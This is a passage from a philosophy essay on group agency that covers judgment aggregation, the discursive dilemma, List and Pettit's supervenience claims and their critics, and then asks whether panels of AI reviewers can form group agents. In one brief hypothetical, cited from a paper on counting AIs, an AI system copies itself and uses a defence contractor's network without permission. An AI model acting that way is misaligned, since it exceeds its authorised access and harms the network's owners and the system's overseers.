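The case of the three judges shows why the conditions clash. Let P be "the contract was valid" and Q be "there was a breach". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". Anonymity implies that it doesn't matter *which* two judges accept a statement, and systematicity implies that it doesn't matter which statement they accept. So the court has to accept either all three statements or none.

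If the court accepts all of them, it accepts P and Q, so deductive closure requires it to accept "both", which contradicts "not both". If it accepts none of them, it doesn't accept "not both", so completeness requires it to accept "both". But P follows from "both", so deductive closure requires it to accept P, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of them. Either way, the court breaks one of the conditions.

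The argument extends to larger groups with an odd number of members. We add people in pairs, where one person accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to P, one to Q and one to "not both", so these three statements always have equal support. In a group with an even number of members, half can accept "P and Q" and half "not both". The group then has to accept both statements, which makes it inconsistent, or neither, which makes it incomplete.

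The argument holds whatever share of the votes a statement needs. A two-thirds rule would violate some of the conditions, and so would a rule under which the minority always wins. The problem also remains if we drop the theorem's assumption that members are perfectly rational. Real people contradict themselves and forget what follows from what they have said, but a procedure that can't handle rational members won't handle every group of less rational ones either.

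List and Pettit admit that systematicity is more controversial than universal domain or anonymity. It makes sense for unrelated questions, such as where to hold the office party and which printer to buy, but less sense when the answer to one question is supposed to be a reason for the answer to another. Ann, Bob and Cy might well think they should settle whether to buy the guard by looking at what they have decided about the danger, the guard and the pay, not by taking another vote.

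### From majority voting to whole sets of judgments

Systematicity resembles a supervenience claim because it implies that the group's judgment on a statement can't differ unless some member's judgment on that statement does. List and Pettit (2006) ask in *Group agency and supervenience* what kind of supervenience can hold between the judgments of a rational group and those of its members.

The strongest claim to consider is that the group accepts a proposition if and only if most of its members do. A weaker claim is that the members' judgments on each proposition determine the group's judgment on it by some rule, and that the rule is the same for every proposition. This is systematicity, so the 2002 theorem counts against it. **Proposition-wise supervenience** is weaker still. It says that the members' judgments on each proposition determine the group's judgment on that same proposition,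 but it allows the rule to vary from one proposition to another. For example, the company could require a simple majority to decide that the danger is serious, but unanimity to buy the guard.

Pettit's test concerns proposition-wise supervenience, because a group that satisfies this condition has its attitudes fixed issue by issue. The condition can fail if the company votes on the premises and infers from the results whether to buy the guard. With the opinions in the table above, the company decides to buy it.

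Before anyone places the order, an electrician visits and persuades Bob and Cy that the danger isn't serious. Nobody changes their mind about anything else.

| | Is the danger serious? (p) | Would the guard work? (q) | Is the loss bearable? (r) | Buy the guard? (p and q and r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bob | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Company | No | Yes | Yes | No |

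All three now reject p, so the company rejects it too and decides not to buy the guard. But every worker opposed buying it before the electrician came and still does. The company's judgment about the guard has changed without any change in the members' judgments about it, so proposition-wise supervenience fails.

The company's decision still depends entirely on what its members think. They changed their minds about the danger, and anyone who knew all their answers and the procedure could have worked out what the company would do. List and Pettit call this kind of dependence **set-wise supervenience**, meaning that the members' whole sets of judgments fix the group's whole set, though not proposition by proposition. List and Pettit think it preserves the individualist idea that group agency is not mysterious, while allowing a group to hold judgments that don't directly match its members' judgments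 on the same questions.

### Can a rational group avoid this?

The electrician's visit shows only that proposition-wise supervenience fails for a company that votes on premises. Some other procedures satisfy it and still produce rational judgments. If the company always adopted Ann's opinions, it would be as consistent as she is, and her judgment on each question would determine the company's. A singularist could accept this case, since "the company thinks" would be shorthand for "Ann thinks".

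There are less dictatorial exceptions. Suppose the company accepts each of p, q, r and "p and q and r" only if all three workers do, and otherwise accepts its negation. Given the opinions in the original table, the company concludes that the danger isn't serious, the guard wouldn't work, the loss isn't bearable, and they shouldn't buy the guard. Its views will always be consistent, because everyone accepts "p and q and r" exactly when everyone accepts each of p, q and r. The procedure satisfies anonymity and proposition-wise supervenience. It violates only systematicity, since the company needs only one vote to accept that the danger *isn't* serious but three to accept that it is.

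A drawback of this procedure is that a single careless worker can commit the company to the view that a dangerous machine is safe. The procedure also stops working if the company has to answer other questions. Suppose an insurer asks whether at least one of p and q is true. All three workers say yes, because Ann accepts q, Bob accepts p and Cy accepts both. By the rule of unanimity, the company says yes too, although it has rejected both p and q.

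Whether a group can form rational judgments one proposition at a time depends partly on its *agenda*, the set of propositions it has to judge. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, say that researchers already know which agendas allow this under requirements modelled on those the economist Kenneth Arrow placed on voting, such as respecting unanimous opinions and not having a dictator. That is presumably why List and Pettit say that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot *generally* be a function of its members' judgments on it. A group that faces only a few questions may be able to judge them rationally one at a time, but a company or a government can't know in advance how the questions it will face will be connected.

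Arrow's theorem also helps to explain why set-wise supervenience doesn't run into a similar impossibility. Arrow required a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. The systematicity condition in *Aggregating sets of judgments* is similar. Without Arrow's requirement, a group can use methods that take account of each voter's whole ranking, such as giving an option more points the higher a voter places it. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality*, a reply to List and Pettit, uses this analogy to explain why they can't derive an impossibility theorem for set-wise supervenience. The workshop case confirms that no such theorem holds, because voting on the premises takes account of whole sets of judgments and gives rational results.

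The reply also argues that there are empirical reasons to doubt whether set-wise supervenience holds for "doxastic rationality", meaning rationality in what one believes. This claim is about whether a group's beliefs are rational, not which beliefs it holds. A muddled committee might have a meticulous secretary who checks every new decision against the minutes, so that the committee's record is more consistent than any member's opinions. We couldn't then tell how rational the committee was from the rationality of its members alone. But its decisions could still depend on what its members, including the secretary, think and do.

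### Straw votes

The workshop is unusual because the workers know from the start which questions are premises. Most groups face questions one at a time. In an example from List and Pettit, a political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it has also promised not to borrow, it can't consistently reject the cuts, but a majority may well want to.

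Pettit's solution is the *straw-vote procedure*. When a new question comes up, the members take a provisional vote and check whether the majority's answer is consistent with what the group has already decided. If it is, the group adopts it. If it isn't, the members consider the different ways to remove the inconsistency and choose one. They might reject the majority's answer, or keep it and give up an earlier decision. The party could cut other spending after all, but it could also cancel the tax cut, leave defence spending unchanged or start borrowing.

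Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy use this procedure. They accept p in March, q in April and r in May, each time by two votes to one. In June they take a straw vote on the guard, and all three vote against buying it. They can now buy it anyway, or give up p, q or r.

Their judgments on the four questions don't tell us which repair they will choose. If the company gives up p, it will agree with Ann on all four questions. If it gives up q, it will agree with Bob, and if it gives up r, with Cy, so each of them might want a different repair. To predict the outcome, we need to know other things, such as how confident each of them is, who minds most about being overruled, and whether they think wasting the money would be worse than getting a shock. Cy might say that he can't really afford the guard but would rather spend the money than risk electrocution, in which case they may buy it.

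Even their rankings of the repairs may not settle the choice. Suppose Ann would most like to give up p, then q, then r. Bob's order is q, r, p, and Cy's is r, p, q. Two of the three would rather give up p than q, two q than r, and two r than p. Whatever they give up, a majority would have preferred to give up something else. They will need a chair with a casting vote, or a rule about the order in which to compare the options.

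The order of the original questions can also change the company's judgments, even if the workers' opinions stay the same. Suppose the company never revises an earlier decision. If it votes on p, q and r before it considers the guard, it will have to buy the guard. But if it starts with the guard, it will decide not to buy it. It can then accept p and q by two votes to one, but it will have to reject r and conclude that the loss of pay isn't bearable, although two of the three workers think it is.

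So the members' judgments on the questions at issue don't fix the group's judgments by themselves. Set-wise supervenience holds only if the group uses a procedure that takes nothing else into account, such as voting on the premises. When the members choose how to repair inconsistencies, the base must also include what they think about the possible repairs, what the group decided earlier and in what order, and which procedure they follow. An individualist can accept most of these additions, because they consist largely of what people think and have said and done, which global supervenience allows. She would have more trouble if the workers tossed a coin, because how a coin lands, like the spoiled milk at Starbucks, isn't a fact about any individual.

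The additions don't help someone who wants to reduce the company's view of each issue to its members' views of the same issue. Under the straw-vote procedure, the company's view of the pay rise may depend on what Bob said about the guard in April and how stubborn he was in June.

### What real groups give up

Any group that has to decide connected questions must give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. List and Pettit go through them in turn, and some real groups relax several at once.

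Companies often relax anonymity, the requirement that all members have an equal say. Shareholders and employees may have different opinions about a company's plans, but the directors have the authority to decide, which makes the company's decisions quick and coherent. Groups can limit this inequality by letting members appeal, as shareholders can by revolting, or by giving those in charge power only when the members' votes contradict one another.

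Committees that vote on premises relax systematicity. A promotions committee may vote separately on whether a candidate has the formal qualifications, enough experience and the ability to get on with colleagues, and promote her if the answer to each is yes. It can then give reasons for its decision that the committee as a whole accepts, but it may promote someone whom every member would have turned down.

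The members must also agree on which questions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that there is no independent way to identify a premise. One member may think it obvious that the candidate isn't ready for promotion, and conclude that there must be something wrong with her experience. Another may start with her experience and conclude that she is ready. Both are reasoning correctly, though each treats as a premise what the other treats as a conclusion. The premises must also be logically independent of one another, or the votes on them could be contradictory before the committee reached a conclusion. Even a good set of premises may not settle some other question, such as what salary to offer.

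Voting on premises also gives people a reason to misreport their opinions. Ann thinks the guard would be a waste of money because the danger is slight, but she can see that the company is going to buy it. If she pretends to agree with Bob that it wouldn't work, a majority will reject q and the company will keep the pay rise, which she believes is the right decision.

Other groups relax universal domain by trying to prevent combinations of opinions that would make the majority inconsistent. Members can still disagree, as long as they can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. List and Pettit call this *unidimensional alignment*. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the majority's opinions match hers and are consistent if hers are.

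Ann, Bob and Cy can't form such a line. Ann alone rejects p, Bob alone rejects q and Cy alone rejects r, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. If they talked for long enough, they might come to differ only in how cautious they are, and then they could line up from most to least cautious. But this isn't guaranteed, and discussion sometimes drives people further apart.

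A group can also give up completeness and accept only answers that have overwhelming support. List and Pettit report List's result that, if there are k questions, the group's judgments will be consistent as long as it accepts only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. Fewer than one member in k disagrees with any accepted answer, and there are at most k accepted answers, so the dissenters can't include everyone, even if no one dissents twice. At least one member therefore agrees with every accepted answer, and since her judgments are consistent, the group's are too.

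The workshop has four questions, so an answer needs more than three-quarters of the votes, which means all three people must agree. The company would refuse to buy the guard and have no opinion about the danger, the guard's effectiveness or the pay. It could manage with that for now, but the required majority rises quickly as questions are added. A group of a hundred people with twenty questions would need at least 96 votes for each answer. List and Pettit say that a group that can act only when there is significant agreement would usually be in "a state of suspended animation".

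The remaining options are to tolerate contradictions or to refuse to draw the conclusions that follow from what the group has already accepted. Groups sometimes end up in this position by accident, as when a party promises lower taxes, higher spending and no borrowing. But List and Pettit think neither could be a sensible policy, because judgments like these can't guide action. Ann, Bob and Cy would have accepted every reason for buying the guard but decided not to buy it, and as a company they couldn't explain that decision to the electrician.

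How often such conflicts arise in courts, where lawyers first noticed them, is a separate question. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of whether the dilemma commits social scientists to group minds, using the force of a court's reasoning as precedent. It finds no discontinuity between the attitudes of the court and those of its members, and concludes that the theory of aggregating judgments bears on how we should design institutions. The finding is consistent with the theorem, which limits the procedures a court could adopt but doesn't predict how its judges will vote.

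## Is a group agent anything over and above its members?

Ann, Bob and Cy's company can decide to buy a safety guard that all three of them would have voted against. This doesn't show that the workshop contains anything besides three people and their machines. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit ask whether groups can be "unified rational agents over and above their individual members", and answer that they can. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) considers this the book's key question but disagrees with their answer.

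List and Pettit hold that group agents exist and that these agents' attitudes and actions supervene on what their members contribute. They reject two more extreme views. Emergentists, as List and Pettit use the word, think that a group's mind is something new that the members' contributions don't fix, while eliminativists think that there are no group agents.

They also want more than the realism Pettit associates with Hobbes. The members of a group could authorise one person to speak for them, so that the group counts as thinking whatever she says. The group would exist, but we could describe it completely by talking about the spokeswoman and the people who authorised her. Pettit calls this *redundant realism*. He and List defend a non-redundant realism, on which someone who talked only about the members would miss something.

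### Three meanings of "over and above"

Someone who says that a group agent is over and above its members might mean that it is a *further thing*, an object distinct from each member and from all of them together. Hansson Wahlberg thinks that a football team is a further thing. But a club that always does what its president says could also be a further thing, and redundant realism is enough for a club like that, so a group agent could be a further thing and still be redundant.

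"Over and above" could also mean that there is a *further fact* about what the group thinks that the facts about its members don't settle. If there were such a fact, supervenience would fail. Suppose that three workers at another company have exactly the same opinions as Ann, Bob and Cy, but vote only on the conclusion and so keep their pay rise. The workers' opinions alone therefore don't fix what each company decides. But the example doesn't reveal a further fact, because the two sets of workers also differ in how they have agreed to make decisions, which is part of what they contribute.

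List and Pettit need the claim that group agents are indispensable in explanation. They say that a group agent's attitudes are not "readily reducible" to those of individuals, and they call their arguments epistemological, or about what we can know. It is so hard to predict what a group agent will do from facts about its members that we have good reason to treat the group as an agent and ignore the details, just as we ignore neurons when we treat people as agents. This claim is modest, because it allows that somebody with unlimited time and information could predict what the group will do without treating it as an agent. But List and Pettit also draw the stronger conclusion that group agents exist.

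### Believing and accepting

List and Pettit rely on the fact that a company's view on one question can depend on its members' views on other questions. A critic can reply that "depends on" is ambiguous, because the members' views could either cause the company's view or constitute it. Pettit drew the same distinction using immunity, which a vaccination causes and antibodies constitute.

The votes on the danger, the guard and the pay produce the company's intention to buy the guard. But once Ann, Bob and Cy have counted the votes, the intention may consist simply in all three accepting, on the company's behalf, that it will buy the guard. They place the order, clear a space for the guard and stop talking about the pay rise. Accepting something is weaker than believing it. Ann can accept the purchase while thinking it a waste of money, just as a barrister can proceed on the basis that her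 client is innocent without believing it. If a company's view always consists in its members' acceptance of that same view, we can match the company's attitudes with theirs one proposition at a time after all.

This objection shows that we can't infer irreducibility from set-wise supervenience alone, but it is less convincing as a general account of what groups think. A payroll clerk at a large firm neither accepts nor rejects the firm's plan to open a factory in Poland, because she has never heard of it. Pettit requires only that members *acquiesce* in the group's procedures, however well they understand them. The critic could say that the plan consists in acceptance by the relevant managers, but we would have to describe the firm's organisation to say who they are. Even in the workshop, the workers accept the purchase because the company's procedure led to it, so their acceptance doesn't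 help us predict what the company will decide next.

Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, approaches irreducibility by looking at sentences about groups. "The Simpsons went to church" means that Homer went, Marge went, and so on. "Russell and Whitehead wrote *Principia Mathematica*" doesn't mean that each of them wrote it, but we may still be able to explain the sentence by saying what each man did. Botting counts a group as strongly autonomous if we can't eliminate the word for the group from our analysis. He thinks the discursive dilemma shows only that the analysis has to mention the group's procedures. That seems right about the workshop, where we can say who voted for what and what they had agreed to do with the votes. But nobody could write out the analysis for a firm with forty thousand employees and a century of meeting minutes, and List and Pettit claim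 only that we can't *readily* reduce a group's attitudes.

### Which theory needs group agents?

If we believe in group agents because they are indispensable to a theory, our reason is only as good as the theory. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, contrasts this case with physics, where some theories have no serious rivals. Social scientists have no comparable theory of group minds, and many explain the actions of parties and firms in terms of individuals. According to Roth, List and Pettit write as if there were a well-established theory on which firms are agents and markets are not. But they cite no such theory, and instead point out that we can resent a firm, protest against it or threaten it.

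Treating a group as an agent may even make our predictions worse. Moen observes in *Redundant Group Agency* that members often have an incentive to misreport their beliefs, as Ann does when she wants to keep the pay rise. If she pretends to think the guard wouldn't work, the company will "believe" it, although two of its three workers don't. A salesman who took this belief at face value would offer to demonstrate the guard, when he would do better to find out what Ann wants.

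Moen's argument limits how often we should treat groups as agents, but doing so helps in other cases. Suppose a company has refused to borrow money for twenty years, and everyone who worked there at the start has left. A salesman who knows this can predict that the company will refuse to buy a guard on credit, whoever is now on the shop floor. An individualist may say that the salesman needs to know only that the staff follow the minute book. But to predict a refusal, he must also know which decisions are in the book, and then he knows the company's policy.

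Explanations that appeal to group agents are much less secure than those of physics, so we should be less confident that group agents exist than that electrons do. Still, few people deny that inflation exists just because economics is less exact than physics.

### Useful descriptions and real things

Spiegel grants that talk of group agents can be convenient, but denies that convenience is a reason to believe in them. She draws a comparison with thermodynamics, where the gas laws are much easier to use than a description of every particle's behaviour, yet physicists can reduce those laws to statistical mechanics. She thinks anthropologists, with the help of AI, may become able to describe more and more group behaviour in terms of individuals.

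This comparison seems to favour List and Pettit. When physicists explained the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules, they didn't conclude that gases have no temperature. A better example for Spiegel would be the average taxpayer. It may be true that the average taxpayer has 1.7 children, but no such person exists. Whether a company is more like the temperature or the taxpayer depends on what it takes to be an agent. If representing the world and acting on goals is enough, as List and Pettit think, a company can be one. Spiegel replies that the analogy with individual people fails because we have separate indications that people have minds. This reply would be strong if an agent had to be conscious, but List and Pettit's definition doesn't require that.

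Spiegel also argues that supervenience can't establish that group agents exist, since we have to assume they exist before we can say they supervene on anything. She is right, but List and Pettit can still use supervenience to explain how group agents could exist without a mysterious force.

Spiegel replaces group agents with individuals who *synchronize* their intentions. She draws on Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. When chimpanzees hunt monkeys, each tries to catch the prey for itself. Early humans learned to hunt an antelope together, with a common goal and a role for each hunter. From about 150,000 years ago, people in much larger groups could cooperate with strangers because they had all learned the same conventions. Tomasello sometimes calls hunting partners a "we", which Spiegel reads as shorthand for what the individuals do.

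Pettit could accept all of this. For him, hunters who merely carry out one plan together are not a group agent, and neither are the strangers on the beach. The workshop is a harder case for Spiegel, because nobody there wanted to buy the guard. She says that the members of a group must at least agree on being a group, and that everything else the group does follows from their intentions by some rule, usually a complicated one. List and Pettit could say nearly the same about how a group agent works, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the result an agent.

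### Blaming the group

The disagreement has practical consequences when people do wrong. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook about five billion dollars for privacy violations. List and Pettit think that we should sometimes hold a group responsible as well as the individuals who acted for it, because this gives the other members an incentive to change how the group works. Spiegel answers that only individuals feel punishment. An innocent employee may lose her job because of a fine, while those who made the decision keep theirs. Spiegel would prefer rules that make a particular person answerable for each task. Whether her proposal would work better is an empirical question, and the answer wouldn't settle whether groups are agents, because blaming groups could be useful or harmful whether or not they are agents.

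Sometimes a group seems to be to blame when none of its members is. Botting discusses an example from the philosopher David Copp, in which a gunman threatens to kill a Prime Minister unless she frees a dangerous prisoner. Only she can authorize the release, and she gives in. Copp holds that the threat to her life excuses her but not the government, which has no life to lose, so the government is responsible although she isn't. Botting agrees, but thinks that the government's responsibility still derives from hers. She did have a duty to keep the man in prison, and she broke it for a private reason that the government doesn't share. If Botting is right, a group can deserve blame that none of its members deserves, even if the group isn't an agent in its own right.

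### Who signs the cheque?

Roth suggests that Pettit may be relying on the members' need to make their group rational to get what they want, rather than on a scientific theory. Pettit says, for example, that a political party can't tolerate inconsistent policies, because it would become a "laughing-stock". Roth asks who has this need. If the party has it, Pettit is assuming that the party is already an agent. If an individual member has it, she may be acting against her own judgment, and then her reasoning is too confused to support a conclusion about what exists. Or she may intend to help keep the party consistent, and then her intention can explain what the party does.

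List and Pettit could reply that she does intend this. Ann isn't irrational if she signs a cheque for a guard she didn't want, because she may care more about the company keeping to its decisions than about winning this argument. Roth thinks that such intentions close much of the gap between the group's mind and its members' minds. They do close some of it, but we can't infer what the company will decide from Ann's intention to do whatever it decides.

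Roth also raises a harder problem about the cheque. If you decide on Tuesday to go for a bike ride on Saturday, your intention settles the question, and you don't normally ask it again on Saturday unless something has changed. Pettit says that it is up to individual people whether to act for the group or for themselves. But if it is still up to Ann whether to sign, the company hasn't settled the question, so Roth doubts that it intends to buy the guard. Being able to predict that she will sign isn't enough, because someone whose prediction fails can just revise it, while someone who at first fails to carry out an intention will normally try again.

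Roth proposes that Ann can act *directly* on the company's intention, treating the question as settled, just as she treats her own earlier decisions. This resembles Paprzycka's claim that people sometimes act on another person's desire without having a matching desire of their own. Roth's account describes much office work well, since a clerk who pays an approved invoice doesn't usually ask herself first whether to support the firm. Ann can still refuse to sign, just as you can abandon your bike ride without showing that you never intended to go. Roth thinks Pettit needs something like this account, but isn't yet convinced that groups have minds of their own.

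### Courts that contradict themselves

List and Pettit assume that group agents are rational, and infer that no simple rule, such as majority voting, determines a group's attitudes from its members' attitudes. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the impossibility results but thinks that the group intentions we can identify do follow from members' attitudes by rules, and that groups are therefore not fully rational.

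His argument is about how we find out what a group thinks. We can learn what Ann thinks without knowing anything about her neurons, because she can tell us. A company can't speak for itself, and its spokeswoman can't look into its mind, so she has to know how the members voted and which rule turns their votes into a decision. But such rules can produce an intention that conflicts with the group's beliefs.

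Flanagan gives the example of *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), in which five of the nine US Supreme Court justices upheld a law, three on one ground and two on another, although a majority rejected each ground. People still say the Court upheld the law. Flanagan concludes that a group's intentions have to meet only minimal standards. We would hesitate to attribute an intention to a group that preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, but we don't insist that a group's intentions fit its beliefs.

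The weak point in this argument is the claim that we need to know the rule. A dog can't tell us what it wants either, but we can work it out from its behaviour. Similarly, a firm can infer that a competitor is about to open shops in France from the leases it signs and the staff it hires, without knowing who voted for the plan. Flanagan doubts that conduct can reveal anything as specific as a decision to prohibit a drug, and insists that groups can neither speak nor behave on their own account. But a foreign visitor who saw enough arrests and confiscations could surely work out that a drug was illegal.

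What counts as a rule also matters. Flanagan counts List and Pettit's example of the straw-vote procedure as a rule, because the members vote on how to remove each inconsistency. List and Pettit officially don't count it as one. If it is a rule, a group can follow a rule and still be rational in many cases. Flanagan points out that courts don't take this further vote. A company has more reason to, because it has to act on its decisions, and contradictory ones would get in its way. The *Tidewater* case may therefore show that a court is a rather poor agent, not that all group agents are irrational.

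### Is Ann still one person?

List and Pettit assume that people who form a group agent remain agents in their own right. Rovane (2014) argues in *Group Agency and Individualism* that this assumption is incompatible with their realism. On her view, an agent exists when a set of thoughts forms a single point of view from which to deliberate. This unity always takes effort, and human beings don't have it by nature, so there are no "natural persons". The members of a group can achieve it together. But then some of the thoughts in Ann's head belong to the company's point of view, and what is left is "somewhat smaller than human size". Her life is rationally *fragmented*, because she deliberates about the guard as part of the company and about her mortgage as herself, and neither deliberation draws on everything she thinks.

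Rovane doesn't think votes are a good basis for this unity. People who vote the same way often do so for different reasons, which may lead them to disagree about the next question, so the record of their votes is unlikely to look like the reasoning of one agent.

Pettit's account of acquiescence suggests a reply. He contrasts human groups with a hive of bees, whose members contribute more or less mechanically. People act *intentionally* when they act for a group, though not always voluntarily. Someone may take a factory job to avoid starving, but she knows that her work helps the company, and we can ask her to justify or excuse what she does there. If Ann signs an order for a guard that she knows will injure someone, she can't escape blame by saying that the company's point of view was responsible. We treat her as the same agent at work and at home.

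Rovane could answer that we hold people responsible as whole human beings because we want them to be unified, which is consistent with unity being an achievement. But even if it is, Ann seems to have achieved it. When she hears the company's decision, she can compare it with her own opinion and wonder whether to resign, which requires a point of view that takes in both. Rovane might then say that the company isn't a clear case of a group agent, since she thinks that the further a group is from her standard, the less reason we have to believe it is an agent. List and Pettit can reply that the standard is too high, because a group can represent the world and pursue goals without its members merging their points of view.

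Even if Rovane is right that a human being need not be a single agent, a group agent would still be made up of people's thoughts and actions, and what happens in human lives would still determine what the group thinks.

### What can a believer in group agents keep?

She must give up singularism, but she can keep ontological individualism if she includes the members' procedures and past decisions in the supervenience base. Material things, such as the computer that stores a company's policies, then pose the same problem for her as for other ontological individualists.

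She can also keep Pettit's individualism, because no social force has to override anyone's reasons. Ann signs the cheque either because she wants the company to stick to its decisions or because she treats the matter as settled. Either way, she would stop if she learned that the guard was dangerous.

She can't keep explanatory individualism, at least as a claim about explanations people could actually give. She can accept that the workers' votes and their agreement about how to count them fully explain why the company bought the guard. But group agents would be redundant if she also accepted that facts about individuals explain equally well why a company has refused credit for twenty years, despite a complete change of staff. She must therefore reject the rule that social scientists should seek only individual-level explanations, since a sociologist who followed it would have to treat every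 explanation that cites a firm's policy as unfinished.

Not everyone would describe this as giving up methodological individualism. *The normative standing of group agents* (2012) says that List and Pettit hold this doctrine, understood as the view that good explanations don't posit forces above individuals. Rovane takes it to mean that we can reduce social facts to the psychology of individuals, and says that people who argue for group agency typically deny this. Someone who believes in group agents can consistently reject both such forces and the reduction.

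## Which combination does group agency among AI systems require?

List suggests that companies and courts are already a kind of artificial intelligence, with people instead of chips as the hardware. The members of an AI collective run on chips, but the rules that connect them resemble those of an organisation. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list large collectives of this kind as one of four possible routes to AI more capable than large human organisations, so it matters whether a collective could have goals that none of its members has.

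The members are usually *AI agents*, which are language models (programs that produce text) with tools for tasks such as editing files and running code. Many AI agents can work on one project without forming a group agent. List makes the same point about workers on strike, who act together while each remains a separate agent.

### What fixes what the collective does?

The individualistic base of a company consists of facts about people. List thinks that people usually have only a causal relation to AI systems. Engineers design a system and switch it on, much as parents bring up a child, but what the system then does doesn't consist in anything the engineers think or do. So the base of an AI collective has to start with the AI systems themselves. For each member, it includes the model's *weights* (the numbers fixed by training), its prompt, its stored memory and the messages it has received.

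These facts are not enough. Suppose a software company has three AI reviewers read every update to its app. A routing program passes each update to the reviewers, counts their votes, and releases the update if at least two approve. A rival company has the same three models, with the same prompts, read the same update, but its program requires all three to approve. When two reviewers approve and one doesn't, the first system releases the update and the second doesn't, although the reviewers match in every respect. In the workshop, a difference like this would have shown up in what Ann, Bob and Cy had agreed to. The AI reviewers haven't agreed to anything, and may have no information about how the program counts their votes.

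The base therefore has to include the routing program and any shared files that the reviewers read but none of them owns. It also needs some random numbers, because language models usually choose each word partly by chance. Epstein used a power failure to show that facts about people don't fix everything about a company, and an ordinary line of code is enough to show the same about this collective and its members. With these additions, the base fixes everything the collective does with a given update.

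The boundary of the company's computers is also a natural place to stop adding. An individualist may find this too easy, since a complete description of the computers gives the reviewers no special role. She could instead say that the collective consists of its members and the channels between them, roughly as Hodgson proposed for people.

Supervenience is also easier to test in AI collectives. An engineer can copy a whole collective, change one line in a shared file and run both versions hundreds of times, whereas nobody can rerun a bank failure with one depositor changed.

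### Are copies of one model several members?

If the three reviewers are copies of one model, it is less clear that there are three of them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI system in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's internet connection. Some copies measure the network and others consult outside services. The FBI later arrives because one of the AI systems involved has used a defence contractor's network without permission. Are the original and its copies one agent or eighteen?

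*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates for the individual, drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers. It could be the model, but a model stays the same while its conversations develop. It could be the chip the model runs on, but one chip can handle many conversations at once. It could also be the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Chalmers proposes a *thread*, in which successive runs count as one individual because each takes over the conversation from the last.

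Counting by threads gives three reviewers, which fits List's definition of an agent quite well. If one copy has read the security manual and another has read customers' complaints, they represent different things, and their prompts may give them different goals. Arbel and colleagues instead want to count units that legal penalties can deter, so they look for stable, coherent sets of goals, and they point out that a whole cluster of copies may share one goal. Counted this way, three reviewers with the same goal could be parts of a single agent. They would then not be a group of agents, and the case would not count against singularism.

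Asking copies of a model whether they are the same self wouldn't settle whether they form a group agent. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers tell a model about another deployment with the same weights, context and goals, and ask the model whether that deployment is itself. The answer is evidence of how the model describes itself, but two copies reviewing an update could each insist that they were the same self while one approved it and the other rejected it.

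For voting, what matters is how often the copies make the same mistakes. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, then N voters are worth only this many independent ones:

> N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from the same model. At 0.53, three reviewers are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones, and even a million to fewer than two, so a unanimous vote may reflect a single shared error. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes such errors to common training, to prompts that steer every agent the same way, and to the agents' influence on one another.

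This doesn't show that the copies are one member. Identical twins who always vote the same way are still two people, though a pollster learns little by asking both. But the correlation matters for group agency, because if three copies agreed about everything, the panel's opinion would just be the model's opinion, and talking about what the panel thinks would be redundant.

### Three reviewers and a rule

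Suppose the reviewers do disagree. They have to judge whether an update touches customers' passwords, whether updates that touch passwords should wait for a human to check them, and whether this update should wait.

| | Does it touch passwords? | Should updates that touch passwords wait? | Should this update wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
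| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The pattern comes from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026), which illustrates it with three climate experts and notes that people face similar problems when they combine the inputs of several AI agents. If the routing program adopts the majority's answer to each question, it will record that the update touches passwords and that such updates should wait, but it will still release the update, and nothing in the system will detect the inconsistency. A singularist can also treat "the panel thinks this update can go out" as shorthand for what two of the reviewers think.

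The group's judgments could still be inconsistent if the reviewers gave numbers instead of verdicts. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, and each expert's third figure is the product of the other two. The median estimates of the first two are €106,000 and 26 million, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. Taking averages also gives inconsistent figures.

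Suppose we add a step that detects and repairs inconsistencies. When the three majorities conflict, the program keeps the first two and changes the third, so this update waits even though two of the reviewers would release it. Reviewer 2 then rereads the code and decides that it doesn't touch passwords. Most of the reviewers now think so, which removes the conflict, and the program releases the update. The panel has changed its answer about whether this update should wait, although no reviewer has changed its own answer to that question. As in the workshop, proposition-wise supervenience fails, but the reviewers' whole sets of answers, together with the program, still determine the result.

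The failure of the singularist's shorthand doesn't make the panel an agent, since a spreadsheet could carry out the repair. An agent also needs goals and, according to Pettit, some flexibility. This panel would keep releasing updates the same way even if every one crashed customers' phones. It would be a better candidate for agency if it noticed the crashes, withdrew the updates, revised its rule about which updates should wait, and kept to the new rule after the company replaced all three reviewers.

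It also matters who does the repairing. If a fourth AI system settles every conflict as it sees fit, the panel's final opinion is just that system's opinion, like the opinion of a group that has authorised one person to speak for it. The panel has a stronger claim to group agency if the repair draws on all the reviewers' judgments and on a record of past decisions, so that we can't infer the result from any one member.

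### What do the members have to be like?

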